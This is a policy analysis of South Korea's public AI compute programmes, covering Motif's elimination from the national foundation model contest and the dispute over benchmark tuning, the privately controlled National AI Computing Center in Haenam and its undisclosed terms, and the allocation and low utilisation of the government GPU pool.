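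Motif's chief executive, Lim, also offered a less flattering explanation in November, saying that the deadline and limited resources had kept the company from doing enough post-training on Motif 3 (이, 2026, *모티프, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…글로벌 AI '톱5' 도전*). Post-training follows the main training run and teaches a model to follow requests and finish tasks reliably, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software rewards good attempts. Without it, a capable model can still be annoying to use. 안 likewise describes Motif 3 as a capable model that was not yet a product. Longer access to GPUs might have fixed this, but the ministry gave Motif roughly the same development time as its competitors, so the shortage of time did not put it at a particular disadvantage in the second stage.

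### The ministry's defence

MSIT defends the result mainly on procedure. Its head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, said the ministry had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them on June 17, two months before the result, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 평가 '공정성·기업 보호' 최우선…"투명한 절차로 이의신청 심의* (남, 2026). The ministry revises the goals every six months because AI changes quickly. After critics of the first stage asked for more attention to practical use, it raised the points for this in the expert evaluation from 10 to 15. Kim accepted that Motif's index score was excellent, but said that building a good model and putting it to use are different abilities. He also said the ministry had asked evaluators to judge the models, not the design of their websites.

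A stronger argument concerns incentives. 이 points out that if one index decided the winner, every team would spend the next six months training for it, and the Korean government would in effect be paying to improve its companies' position on a foreign firm's leaderboard. An English-only index is also an odd sole criterion for a programme that is supposed to produce models for Korean users. 안 goes further and compares the contest to procurement. In his view, the government was choosing organisations that could run a national model for years, so it was reasonable to consider capital, staff and distribution as well as technology.

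That reading makes the result more coherent, but it also supports much of the critics' case. Startups lack capital and distribution, and a programme that lends GPUs to developers could be expected to make up for a lack of capital instead of marking them down for it. The ministry's account of Motif's defeat was also less clear than its rules. On August 18, Vice Minister Ryu praised the company's technology as world-class and blamed its defeat on low marks for usability and practical application. He associated those marks with the 75 points outside the index, but those points also included the NIA benchmark and the experts' marks for technology. Two days later, a senior official told Kim that Motif had also fallen short on performance.

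### The dispute over tuning to benchmarks

Rival firms suspected that "benchmaxing" explained the gap between Motif's index score and its other results. The term means choosing training data and methods to raise a model's score on particular tests. The suspicion centred on AfterQuery, an American company that uses benchmarks to find weak points in AI models and sells data to correct them. AfterQuery announced on LinkedIn that it had been the only data partner for Motif 3 and advertised the model's results on several tests. Two of these tests, one on banking tasks and one on working in a computer terminal, belong to the current Artificial Analysis index, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*.

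Lim replied that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent tasks, that a generally useful model needs such data, and that scores rise because the model gets better at those tasks. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports that one competitor said Motif could settle the matter by publishing its scores from before and after the collaboration. That request seems fair, though it came from an anonymous employee of a company competing with Motif for the same GPUs.

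The ministry had already asked Artificial Analysis to look into the suspicions. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and MSIT deducted no points, according to the briefing transcribed in *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026). Memorisation means that a model has learned the answers to a test, and overfitting means that its skill on the test questions doesn't carry over to others. The finding is good evidence against cheating, but it does not rule out that Motif practised more than its rivals on the kinds of task the index contains, which is legal, common and hard to distinguish from ordinary training. Such practice would make the index score somewhat overstate the model's general ability. It would probably not account for a ten-point lead over Upstage, especially as AfterQuery had reportedly offered its services to other teams in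 the contest.

### The objection and its dismissal

Motif at first accepted the result, but a week later, on August 25, it filed an objection, which it published on August 27. In the six-page document, Motif asked for every team's detailed scores, the method for converting benchmark results into points, the experts' criteria and marks, and an account of the user tests. It did not ask for its place back, and said it would stay out of the third stage whatever the ministry decided. 유 suspects a commercial motive, since an official verdict that Motif's model is hard to use could put off future customers.

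The objection had one quick success when MSIT published the full scores on the evening of August 27. On August 18, it had announced only averages and the gaps between first and fourth place, and on August 20 it had added the top score in each part. It had withheld the rest to protect the companies, as it had in the first stage.

This didn't satisfy Motif, which then questioned how the ministry had chosen the experts and how they had marked. Competitors complained to 장 and colleagues that the company kept raising new objections. One said that naming the experts would make it impossible to use them again, and that Korea has few people qualified for the job. But another agreed with Motif that nobody could tell how the ministry had selected the experts or what standards they had applied, and warned against giving benchmarks less weight while the expert marks remained so unclear.

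On September 10, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the ministry's GPU programmes, sent Motif its decision. Kim reports that it gave no reasons, only the word "Dismissed". The ministry said officials would meet the company to explain, and *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026) confirmed this the next day. A private explanation does little to help other startups decide whether to enter such a contest. They can see from the scores that Motif lost points with experts and users, but not what it should have done differently.

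By then the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had publicly questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid. For the third stage, several academics recommended replacing impressions with measurements. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) lists response times, running costs, reliability with outside tools and results from industry trials. Such measurements would also help an unknown company more than a panel's opinion of its plans would.

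### Nvidia's investment and the cost of losing the GPUs

The third-stage allotment that Motif missed was worth around $30 million, almost twice the total the company had raised. It would have provided over one and a half times the GPU hours Motif had for Motif 3. Kan and colleagues feared that Motif might have to leave Korea to find capital and compute.

Instead, on November 9, Motif announced that Nvidia would join its existing investors in a bridge round, an interim funding round between two larger ones. The amount is secret, and the deal had not closed when Lim spoke to 서 on November 18. He said that Nvidia's venture capital arm first made contact in July, after Motif published a preview of Motif 3 and before the ministry announced its result. Nvidia was therefore interested before Motif was eliminated, and the elimination did not deter it. The model that attracted Nvidia was trained on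 government GPUs, so the second-stage allotment was probably worth far more to Motif than its rental price.

Losing its place still hurt Motif. The company announced that it was starting full development of its next model, Motif 4, twelve weeks after its elimination. During that time, the remaining teams had GPUs for the third stage. The state also lent its GPUs without asking for shares, whereas new investors will own part of the company. Reviewers may have marked Motif down for having foreign shareholders, and their decision helped to give it a larger foreign shareholder.

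Motif plans to release Motif 4 with open weights in the first quarter of 2027. Motif wants the model to rank among the world's top five and intends to do much more reinforcement learning and other post-training. Lim says the company now has enough resources for this work. He hasn't decided whether to enter the government's Frontier AI project.

The terms of use for Motif 4 will be tighter. Motif released Motif 3 under the MIT licence, which allows free commercial use, and KT already sells access to it without paying Motif. For Motif 4, the company is considering selling access itself, charging other providers for a licence or taking a share of their revenue. It might have done this even with another public allotment of GPUs, since it has to earn money eventually. But a company that pays for its own GPUs has less reason to give its models away, and Korean firms may have to pay for Motif 4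 even though public GPUs helped make Motif 3 free.

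## South Korea's National AI Computing Center: public aims, private operators

The foundation model contest supplies GPUs only to teams still in it. The National AI Computing Center, under construction in Haenam in the far southwest, is meant to serve a broader group. MSIT wants it to provide about 15,000 advanced AI chips from late 2028, with discounts for startups, smaller firms and universities. But private shareholders own 71% of the company that will run the center, and they will control its prices. The government agreed to this after two tenders on stricter terms attracted no bids.

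### The original offer

MSIT announced its plan for the center on January 22, 2025 and began taking proposals the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center to Open in 2027*. The state and a private consortium would set up a special purpose company to build and run a data center outside the Seoul area. The state would hold 51% of the shares and its partners 49%, and each side would contribute up to 200 billion won over six years.

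Loans would cover most of the remaining cost of a project worth up to 2.5 trillion won. The state-owned Korea Development Bank had set aside the same amount for AI computing infrastructure. It offered loans of up to 15 years at rates close to those on government bonds, with a premium for riskier borrowers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Beyond China DeepSeek... AI Computing Center to Open in 2027*. A long loan keeps yearly payments low, but the operator would have to replace its chips well before it had paid off the loan.

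The center was due to open in 2027 and to reach one exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, by 2030. This target is hard to interpret without knowing the type of arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic usual for AI training, about 450 B200s could reach it in theory, fewer than some individual teams borrowed for the first stage of the contest. The ministry presumably meant the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific supercomputing, in which one exaflops takes many thousands of chips.

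### Why nobody bid

All three mobile carriers, Naver and Kakao attended a briefing, but no consortium had applied by the May 30 deadline, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*. MSIT reopened the tender on June 2 with the same terms and again received no bids by the June 13 deadline. The country elected a new president between the two deadlines, and some firms may have wanted to see the new government's AI policy first, but the firms' complaints were about the terms of the tender.

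Companies were particularly concerned about a put option that required the private shareholders to buy the state's stake, with interest, if the company went into liquidation. If the state had paid in its 200 billion won at the start and the company had failed after six years, the private side would have owed the state about 240 billion won at an interest rate of, say, 3%, and would also have lost its own 200 billion. The state would have had a shareholder's voting rights while its investment was protected like a loan. Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* describes the duty more broadly, as one the government could invoke whenever it wanted. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* reported that companies also complained about joint guarantees and liability for damages.

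The public majority was unattractive to private firms even without this clause. They would have had to run the center while the state could outvote them. The government could also have designated the company a public institution, which would have brought it under state audit. And many of the intended users were startups and universities, which can't pay much.

The plan also reserved up to half of the center's chips for Korean products by 2030, mostly neural processing units (NPUs), which are designed specifically for AI work. Companies had reason to doubt that they could use Korean chips on that scale. In March 2025, Asia Business Daily's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"...57% Budget Cut for Domestic AI Semiconductor Project* reported that the government had cut the budget of its main project for replacing Nvidia GPUs with Korean chips from 940.5 to 403.1 billion won. The chips had fallen short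 of expectations, and a feasibility report found that the project had no plan to secure chips suitable for training. An operator that met the 50% requirement might therefore have been unable to train large models on much of the center's hardware.

### What the government changed

MSIT opened a third tender on September 8, 2025, and this time it gave way on nearly everything the companies had complained about.

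| Term | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 51% | Below 30% |
| Duty to buy back public shares | Yes, with interest | None |
| Korean-made chips | Up to 50% by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plan |
| Changes to the center's policy goals | Board approval, including the government side's consent | Discussion with the board |
| Tax credit on investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |

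The private side also gained full control over services and prices, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. The ministry kept its offer of up to 2.5 trillion won in policy loans (cheap loans from state banks) and promised that state-funded AI projects would consider the center first when they needed compute. That promise gives the operator some protection against idle machines, which is more useful to it than additional public equity.

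The better terms attracted only one bidder, a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the IT services company of the Samsung group. Maru Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, points out that the ministry could check whether the bid met its requirements but couldn't test whether another group would have offered the public more.

The government may also have negotiated at a bad time. At the groundbreaking in August 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said companies had worried about low profits from AI data centers when the project first went to tender, but that the mood had since reversed completely, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. If he is right, companies might have accepted a public majority more readily a year later. But waiting would have delayed a center that had already slipped from 2027 to 2028.

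### The consortium and its company

Samsung SDS brought in two other Samsung companies, the chipmaker Samsung Electronics and the builder Samsung C&T. Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecoms company KT and the smaller cloud company Clush also joined. The regional members are South Jeolla Province, which has since merged with the city of Gwangju, and Southwest Coast Enterprise City Development, which develops the area around the site.

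MSIT had hoped to finalise its choice by the end of 2025 but did not name the consortium as preferred bidder until March 2026. Digital Today reported at the time that the two sides still had to settle the board's make-up and each side's rights and duties. They signed an implementation agreement and a shareholders' agreement in May, and the special purpose company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), launched on June 10.

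KOACC's shareholders are putting in 400 billion won. Samsung SDS holds 30%, public investors 29% and Naver Cloud 26.1%, according to 장 (2026), in *[단독] 국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 닻 올렸다…초대 대표에 삼성SDS 재무통 안정태 선임*. That leaves 14.9% for the other members. Of the public money, 80 billion won comes from MSIT and 36 billion from the National Growth Fund, a state investment fund. An Jeong-tae, the first chief executive, was chief financial officer of Samsung SDS until 2025, and people in the industry told 장 they expected his appointment to increase the company's influence.

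The shareholders' money covers only 16% of the 2.5 trillion won cost, so KOACC has to raise about 2.1 trillion more. If it borrowed all of this from state banks, each percentage point off the interest rate would save it 21 billion won a year at first. By comparison, MSIT's 80 billion won is 16 billion a year over the project's five years. Low-interest loans, which carry no voting rights, may therefore be the state's largest contribution.

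Nobody has yet decided how many chips public users will get. Kim Gwang-nyeon, who leads the ministry's AI computing infrastructure team, said the government and KOACC would settle this once the center existed. Oh Tae-won, who runs KOACC's computing services, said the company planned to give government and public demand top priority, according to 한 (2026), in *국가AI컴퓨팅센터 GPU, B200 확정 아냐…최신 AI 반도체 도입*. The plan is encouraging, but KOACC's shareholders and board make the final decisions.

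### Cost, chips and timetable

Published costs range from just over 2 trillion won, according to Samsung SDS, to 2.5 trillion in most 2026 reports. KOACC broke ground on August 3, 2026. It plans a two-storey building with a 40-megawatt power supply, or about 2.7 kilowatts for each of the 15,000 chips, including their share of cooling and networking. The center should open at the end of 2028. In 2027 KOACC intends to install some chips in a Samsung SDS data center and start a limited service there. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reports that KOACC is still discussing how many chips to provide and who will get them.

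The consortium based its bid on 15,000 B200s. MSIT now says it will choose the most suitable recent chips later, and that 15,000 is a target from the original plan that it may revise, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). This is sensible, because a B200 will be an old chip by late 2028, but newer chips cost more. According to Maru Kim's figures, the government spent 1.46 trillion won on 13,136 GPUs in 2025 and budgeted 2.08 trillion for 9,704 newer ones in 2026. At the 2025 average price, 15,000 chips would cost about 1.7 trillion won, leaving some 800 billion for the building and everything else. At the 2026 price, the chips alone would cost 3.2 trillion. KOACC will have to raise more money or open the center with fewer chips.

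Some of the 15,000 may also be Korean NPUs, although the ministry is still discussing their use with the participating companies. The plan provides for a research zone where designers can test prototypes and another where proven Korean chips will run commercial services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. The plan is much easier on the operator than a fixed quota would be. Korean chipmakers still have some chance of supplying the center, since Samsung SDS already sells a cloud service that runs on chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI, as 이 (2026), in *[기업경쟁력]삼성SDS, AI 인프라 ‘확대’…국산 NPU 서비스 상용화*, reported in July.

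In six months of training, 15,000 B200s could perform 1.2 to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times as much as one finalist's allotment in the contest. That is between an eighth and just over a fifth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model. Reaching it would require KOACC to link all the chips and give them to a single developer, which is unlikely because the center also has to serve startups, universities and ministries.

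The government also has a target of 50,000 advanced GPUs by 2030, which some reports confuse with the center's target. Kim Gwang-nyeon explained that this is a national total, which includes a new supercomputer and the GPUs the state has bought since 2025 and lends out in the meantime. In their joint April 2025 plan, the relevant ministries raised the possibility of moving those purchased GPUs to the center in Haenam in the longer term.

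### Prices for smaller firms

The January 2025 plan promised cheap access for universities, research institutes, startups and smaller companies. MSIT later gave private operators control of prices and favored bidders that proposed discounts. When the parties signed their agreements in May 2026, the ministry announced "competitive rates", with further discounts and vouchers for these users, but didn't announce the size of the discounts.

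The offer's value to a startup depends on the size of the discount. MSIT's valuation of the GPUs in the contest implies a price of about 9,100 won per B200 hour. At that price, eight B200s for six months would cost about 320 million won. A 10% discount would save the startup 32 million won, less than many companies would pay one engineer, while a 50% discount would save 160 million won.

By a rough calculation, KOACC could probably afford a fairly large discount. Its budget of 2.5 trillion won comes to about 167 million won per chip, including the building. If customers used each chip 80% of the time for five years, KOACC would need to charge about 4,800 won an hour to recover this, and more to cover interest, electricity and staff. Five years is optimistic, because customers will pay much less for a chip near the end of that period. Still, the gap between 4,800 and 9,100 won leaves some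 room for a discount.

KOACC's incentive to offer the discount depends on how full the center is. When chips are idle, a startup paying half price brings in extra money, but once the center is full, that startup takes the place of a customer who would pay full price. The discount therefore costs KOACC most when computing power is scarce, which is also when startups have the most trouble finding GPUs. Maru Kim argues that the promise needs a fixed amount of reserved capacity and a rule for deciding between subsidised and commercial customers. Without these, KOACC could offer generous discounts and still keep startups waiting for months.

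### The dispute over disclosure

In October 2026, Kim Sun-min, a legislator on the National Assembly's science committee, tried to find out what the agreements guarantee. The ministry refused to give her the terms of the discounts and vouchers, citing confidentiality clauses in both agreements (김미정, 2026, *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'*). It also refused to disclose the size of the board, the number of directors the public side nominates and the majorities needed for important decisions, calling these trade secrets. It did not disclose the penalties for missing the center's policy goals either.

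Kim Sun-min objected that the state was spending public money while keeping secret what researchers and startups would get for it. She asked the state to disclose the discount criteria, the plan for Korean chips and the penalties, and called for regular outside reviews once the center is running.

MSIT replied that KOACC is a private company, 71% privately owned, so it is not subject to parliamentary or state audits and can't become a public institution. The ministry said it would protect the public purpose by taking part in decisions as a shareholder. It had no allocation plan to disclose, because KOACC would draw one up later based on the technology and the market. The size and schedule of the research zone for Korean chips were also undecided.

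Parts of this reply are reasonable, since a company about to negotiate with chip suppliers has good reason to hide its costs, and nobody can draw up a detailed allocation plan for a building that opens in two years. The secrecy about the board is much harder to justify. South Korea's public company register lists directors by name, so anyone can count them, though it doesn't show who nominated them. The discounts will also have to become public eventually, because startups need to know about them to apply.

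The ministry's reliance on its shareholder rights is the weakest part. Under South Korea's Commercial Act, shareholders can change a company's articles with two-thirds of the votes cast. A 29% stake can't block such a change alone if everyone votes, and it can't force KOACC to reserve chips for universities. The shareholders' agreement may well give the state additional vetoes, and Maru Kim rightly warns against concluding from the ministry's silence that it has none. But the September 2025 terms had already dropped the requirement that the government side consent to changes in policy goals, and the ministry won't say whether the final contract restored it.

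The failed tenders also help explain why legislators have so little information about the center. Companies did not bid partly because a majority public stake could have made the center a public institution. The government attracted a bidder by giving up that majority, but this also removed the audits that would have provided answers to most of Kim Sun-min's questions.

### Shareholders that build models

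Several of KOACC's owners may compete with its customers. Naver Cloud builds its own models, and Kakao and KT tried to enter the foundation model contest. The three remaining contestants, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, are not in the consortium. If they train at the center, they will be customers of a company their rivals partly own.

Suppose Upstage and Naver Cloud both want 2,000 linked GPUs for the same three months, and KOACC has only one such block free. Naver Cloud, which owns over a quarter of KOACC's shares, can expect some influence on the rules for such cases. KOACC would lose no revenue by turning Upstage away, because Naver Cloud would pay for the same chips. Even if Naver Cloud didn't want the chips, it would gain from a competitor's delay. KOACC's staff will also see developers' requests for computing time, which reveal roughly how large a model each developer plans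 to train and when. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were in a similar position when they supplied GPUs to their rivals in the contest.

There may be less trouble than this suggests. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Naver Cloud was adding more than 60,000 GPUs to its own infrastructure, four times the number planned for Haenam, so Naver Cloud has little need to take chips from the center. Samsung SDS, the largest shareholder, mainly wants paying customers. A rival that felt mistreated could also complain to the ministry, which holds a stake and controls many of the state projects that KOACC hopes to serve.

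A conflict over prices is more likely. Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud sell computing from their own data centers. If KOACC rented GPUs to startups at half the market price, some would leave its shareholders' clouds. Naver Cloud gets only 26.1% of any profit KOACC makes on a customer but keeps all the profit on a customer who stays in its own cloud, so it has a reason to prefer small discounts, whether or not it wants to hold back rival models.

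Shareholders may also earn money as suppliers. Samsung C&T could build the center, and KOACC will presumably pay Samsung SDS for space during the early service in 2027. Such contracts can be sensible, because the consortium chose its members for these skills. But Maru Kim notes that their legitimacy depends on independent review and on who has to approve them, and the agreements covering this are secret.

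MSIT does not appear to have published any rule on how KOACC must treat customers that compete with its owners. The Commercial Act, which applies to companies generally, offers some protection. It requires two-thirds of a company's directors to approve any contract with a shareholder that owns 10% or more, and the terms must be fair. This covers a lease from Samsung SDS or a sale of GPU time to Naver Cloud, but not a decision to make Upstage wait, because Upstage owns no shares and KOACC would have no contract with it to review.

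## South Korea's government GPU pool: small allotments and idle chips

The Haenam center won't open before late 2028. Until then, startups, universities and ministries that want public GPUs mostly borrow them from the government GPU pool, the chips the state has bought since 2025. Applicants to the pool's first call asked for more than three times as many GPUs as it offered. Yet in September 2026 the pool's GPUs were busy only about half the time.

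### Buying through cloud companies

MSIT bought its GPUs through three cloud companies that already had data centers because the national center did not yet exist. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), in the OECD's policy database, gives the following split of the 2025 purchase. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Company | GPUs bought in 2025 | For government use | Left for the company |
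|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200s | 6,120 | 1,536 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200s | 2,296 | 760 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200s | 2,040 | 384 |

The companies house and run the machines and keep about a fifth of them for their own use, presumably as payment. NHN Cloud has linked 510 of its eight-GPU servers into one cluster of 4,080 B200s, four times what a contest finalist gets. The hardware could support a fairly large training run, but the lending rules divide most of it into much smaller allotments.

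MSIT had hoped to start lending GPUs in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*. The first users got theirs about four months later.

### Who can borrow, and what they pay

NIPA oversees the lending, the industry association KAIT deals with applicants and monitors use, and the cloud companies provide the GPUs over the internet. *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), the April 2026 guide for applicants, limits the open calls to small and medium-sized companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes. A company can apply once for each AI product and a university once for each professor's lab. Applicants can request 16 to 256 H200s or 16 to 128 B200s for each project.

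Experts score applications out of 100, with 40 points for technical and social impact, 30 for the contribution to Korean AI (including open-source releases) and 30 for the applicant's ability to carry out the plan. NIPA then assigns GPUs to projects with at least 70 points, starting with the highest score. Users may use the GPUs to train models and do research, but not to run commercial services.

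Universities and research institutes pay nothing if they publish their results. Companies pay 3.2 million won a month for a server with eight H200s and 6.4 million for one with eight B200s, according to the official notice, 과학기술정보통신부's *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」사용자 수시 모집 공고문* (2026). With 730 hours in a month, the B200 price is

6,400,000 won ÷ (8 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ 1,100 won per GPU hour

That is about 12% of the 9,100 won implied by the ministry's valuation of the contest GPUs. A startup that borrows 16 B200s for six months pays about 77 million won instead of roughly 640 million. Companies whose chief executive is 39 or younger pay half the standard fee. Ha Jeong-woo, deputy chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, called the GPU supply the past year's most effective AI policy and said startup founders were extremely pleased, according to Money Today (2026). The low prices make that easy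 to believe, but founders' satisfaction doesn't show that they are using the GPUs.

### Where the GPUs went

The first call, which closed in January 2026, offered 4,336 GPUs. DigitalToday reports that 514 applicants asked for 13,712, and that MSIT chose 159 projects and gave them 4,224. Universities got 62% of these (2,624), companies 30% (1,288) and research institutes 7% (312). The chosen projects received an average of 27 GPUs each, the same as the average request among all applicants. MSIT met the shortage by rejecting two-thirds of the applicants, and doesn't seem to have cut the others' requests by much.

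A second call in March offered more than 2,000 B200s to companies only, and users had to return them by July 31 (과학기술정보통신부, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 모집(26-1차) (산업계 대상) 공고문*, 2026). Most were probably GPUs that MSIT had set aside for the contest teams, who didn't need them until August. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야* (한, 2026) reports that MSIT passed 2,232 of the reserved GPUs to companies, universities and institutes in the meantime, based on data that MSIT and NIPA gave to the legislator Choi Hyung-du.

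Ministries' national AI projects began receiving GPUs in April, and the three contest finalists followed in August. Large firms can't apply in the open calls, but SK Telecom and LG AI Research together hold about a fifth of the pool through the contest. That is more than all the small companies combined received in the first call. Upstage holds another tenth. If the first-call projects have kept their GPUs, about 2,900 remain for the ministries' projects and later applicants.

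### What the use figures measure

Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reported that 51.8% of 10,104 GPUs, spread over 215 projects, were in use in September 2026. The average monthly use rate in the audit data rose from 26.8% in March to 51.5% in September, and the two September figures are so close that they probably come from the same measure. An average of about 52% could mean that every GPU was busy for half the month, rather than that 4,900 GPUs were never used. An MSIT official also said that users had all of the GPUs and that practically none were left over.

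The government's larger totals include GPUs at much earlier stages. MSIT said it had secured about 35,000 of the 50,000 GPUs it wants, but that figure counts orders and converts newer chips into B200 equivalents. The table counts actual chips as of autumn 2026. Its first two rows include 8,500 for a national supercomputer, separate from the pool.

| Stage | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Ordered | About 32,000 |
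| In service or under installation | About 24,200 |
| In service, including the cloud companies' share | About 13,100 |
| Assigned to the 215 projects | 10,104 |
| Busy at a typical moment (51.8% of those assigned) | About 5,200 |

Spending is an equally poor guide. In June 2026, MSIT chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the cloud startup Elice Group for a second purchase of 7,688 B300s and 2,016 Vera Rubin chips (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). By the end of August, the ministry counted 80% of that budget as spent, although NIPA was still holding more than a third of that amount for later payments. By October 8, only 27% of the GPUs had arrived. Choi has asked the government to publish separate figures for GPUs under contract, delivered and running (박, 2026, *최형두 의원 "GPU 확보보다 활용 중요...예산·인프라 계획 점검*). Publishing them would cost almost nothing and would have prevented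 most of the confusion.

A busy GPU may still do little useful work. NIPA forbids users to run programs like GPU Burn, which only keep a chip busy, so the official rate probably measures how much of the time a chip is running something. SK Telecom's H200s were presumably busy for nearly all of the A.X K1 run, but they did useful computation at only about 21% of their peak rate.

The finding that about 70% of state-supported GPUs had use rates below 50% comes from a different programme, in which the government rents GPUs from cloud companies and lends them mainly to industry. In April 2025, 관계부처 합동 listed this programme separately from the GPU purchase. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reported that 443 of the programme's 620 GPUs in 2025 and 350 of its 478 in 2026 had use rates below 50%, according to data that the legislator Kim Woo-young obtained.

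These numbers show how use was spread across the GPUs, so they can't be compared directly with the pool's average. In 2026, 84 of the rented GPUs ran at 50–80% and 44 at 80% or more. The programme's average could have been as low as 16% if the 350 GPUs below 50% were idle and the others ran at the bottom of their ranges. It could have been almost 60%, higher than the pool's, if every GPU ran near the top of its range. MSIT did not explain how it calculates the usage rate.

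### Why the GPUs were idle

Some idle time is normal. MSIT says that even skilled users reach only 50–60% utilization. If 60% is a realistic ceiling, better management of the pool would gain the equivalent of about 800 GPUs, not 4,900. However, the ministry has an interest in reporting a low ceiling, and a team in the middle of a long training run should do far better. The software company Cast AI found average utilization of only 5% in corporate cloud clusters (박, 2026, *기업 GPU 활용률 5% 불과”…엘리스·노타·래블업 등 해법 제시*), but it sells tools for improving such clusters.

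Late starts explain much of the low use. Users got their GPUs about six months after the purchase contracts, and the average use rate took roughly another five months to reach 50%. A company in the March call had less than four months in total to use its GPUs. The contest finalists joined in August, so the rise in the average since March doesn't prove that the early users got faster. If the finalists kept 3,000 GPUs busy 80% of the time, everyone else averaged only about 40% in September.

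There is less evidence that a shortage of engineers leaves GPUs idle. Training on several servers at once takes people who can divide and schedule the work, and small companies and university labs struggle to hire them. 남 and 한 cite a 2023 survey of 2,354 Korean AI companies in which 82% agreed that they were short of staff. The companies rated the seriousness of this problem at 4.25 out of five, compared with 3.62 for the shortage of computing power. That makes the explanation plausible, but the survey came before the pool and didn't ask about idle GPUs. There is even less evidence that a lack of data is responsible, although NIPA evidently worries about both, since it will check applicants' data and staff from 2027.

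The way NIPA lends GPUs probably causes much of the idleness. Each project gets at least two whole servers for a fixed period. A lab that trains on its 16 GPUs for two weeks and then spends two weeks studying the results has a use rate of 50%, even though it has done nothing wrong. The lab can't lend its idle GPUs to another group, and a startup can't use its idle GPUs to serve customers. Neither has much reason to ask for fewer, since the lab pays nothing and the startup pays an eighth of their value.

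Meanwhile, other users are short of GPUs. The Korean weather agency needs 108 more for its AI research and borrows more than 80% of those it has, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 기상청 AI, GPU 10장 중 8장 ‘남의 것’*. It has to reapply every six or twelve months, and its research stops for months each time. A shared queue, like those on many scientific supercomputers, would help with both problems. Users submit jobs, and any free GPU takes the next one. A queue suits short experiments better than months-long training runs, which need the same GPUs throughout.

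Weak enforcement is a more convincing explanation for the idle chips than weak monitoring. KAIT can monitor GPU use in real time, and the April guide already allowed NIPA to take back GPUs after a warning. But the guide defined low use only as below "a certain level", without a number, so neither side knew when a warning was due.

### The 20% rule

Under a rule NIPA set on November 26, 2026, a project that uses its GPUs less than 20% of the time for two months in a row has to explain why. After a review, NIPA can reclaim the GPUs and give them to someone else, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*.

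This threshold is low. A project that stays at 21%, or alternates between 10% and 25%, can keep its GPUs all year and leave them idle for more than nine months. The process also takes at least two months plus the review, which is most of a four-month loan. The rule should recover GPUs from projects that have stalled or never started, but it will do little about the many moderately wasteful users.

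The whole pool averaged only 27% in March, so a much higher threshold, such as 50%, would have taken GPUs from many teams that were still setting up. It would also encourage users to run pointless experiments to protect their allotment, and these are much harder to detect than GPU Burn. The guide also lets users above 70% in the previous month get additional GPUs when some become free, which is a better incentive.

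### What the B300 trial's allotments could train

NIPA tested its first B300s with users from October 30 to December 11, 2026. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) reports that NIPA offered 480 of the GPUs free to small companies, universities and research institutes, with 8 to 32 for each project. That is enough for 15 to 60 projects. The test was meant to find faults before the regular service starts, so nobody expected it to produce large models, but its allotments were similar in size to those in the rest of the pool.

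The B300's main gains over the B200 are in memory and low-precision arithmetic, so the calculation below assumes the B200's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Forty-three days are 3.7 million seconds. At 40% of peak, the hardware formula gives the largest allotment

32 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (3.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

SK Telecom's figures for A.X K2 imply 23%, which gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Eight GPUs provide a quarter of that.

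Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. A team with 32 B300s could do this in 17 to 29 days. A team with eight would need 68 to 117 days and would run out of time. The finished model would probably be weak by current standards, because SK Telecom used ten times as many tokens to train A.X K1. Training A.X K1 on 32 B300s would take two to four years.

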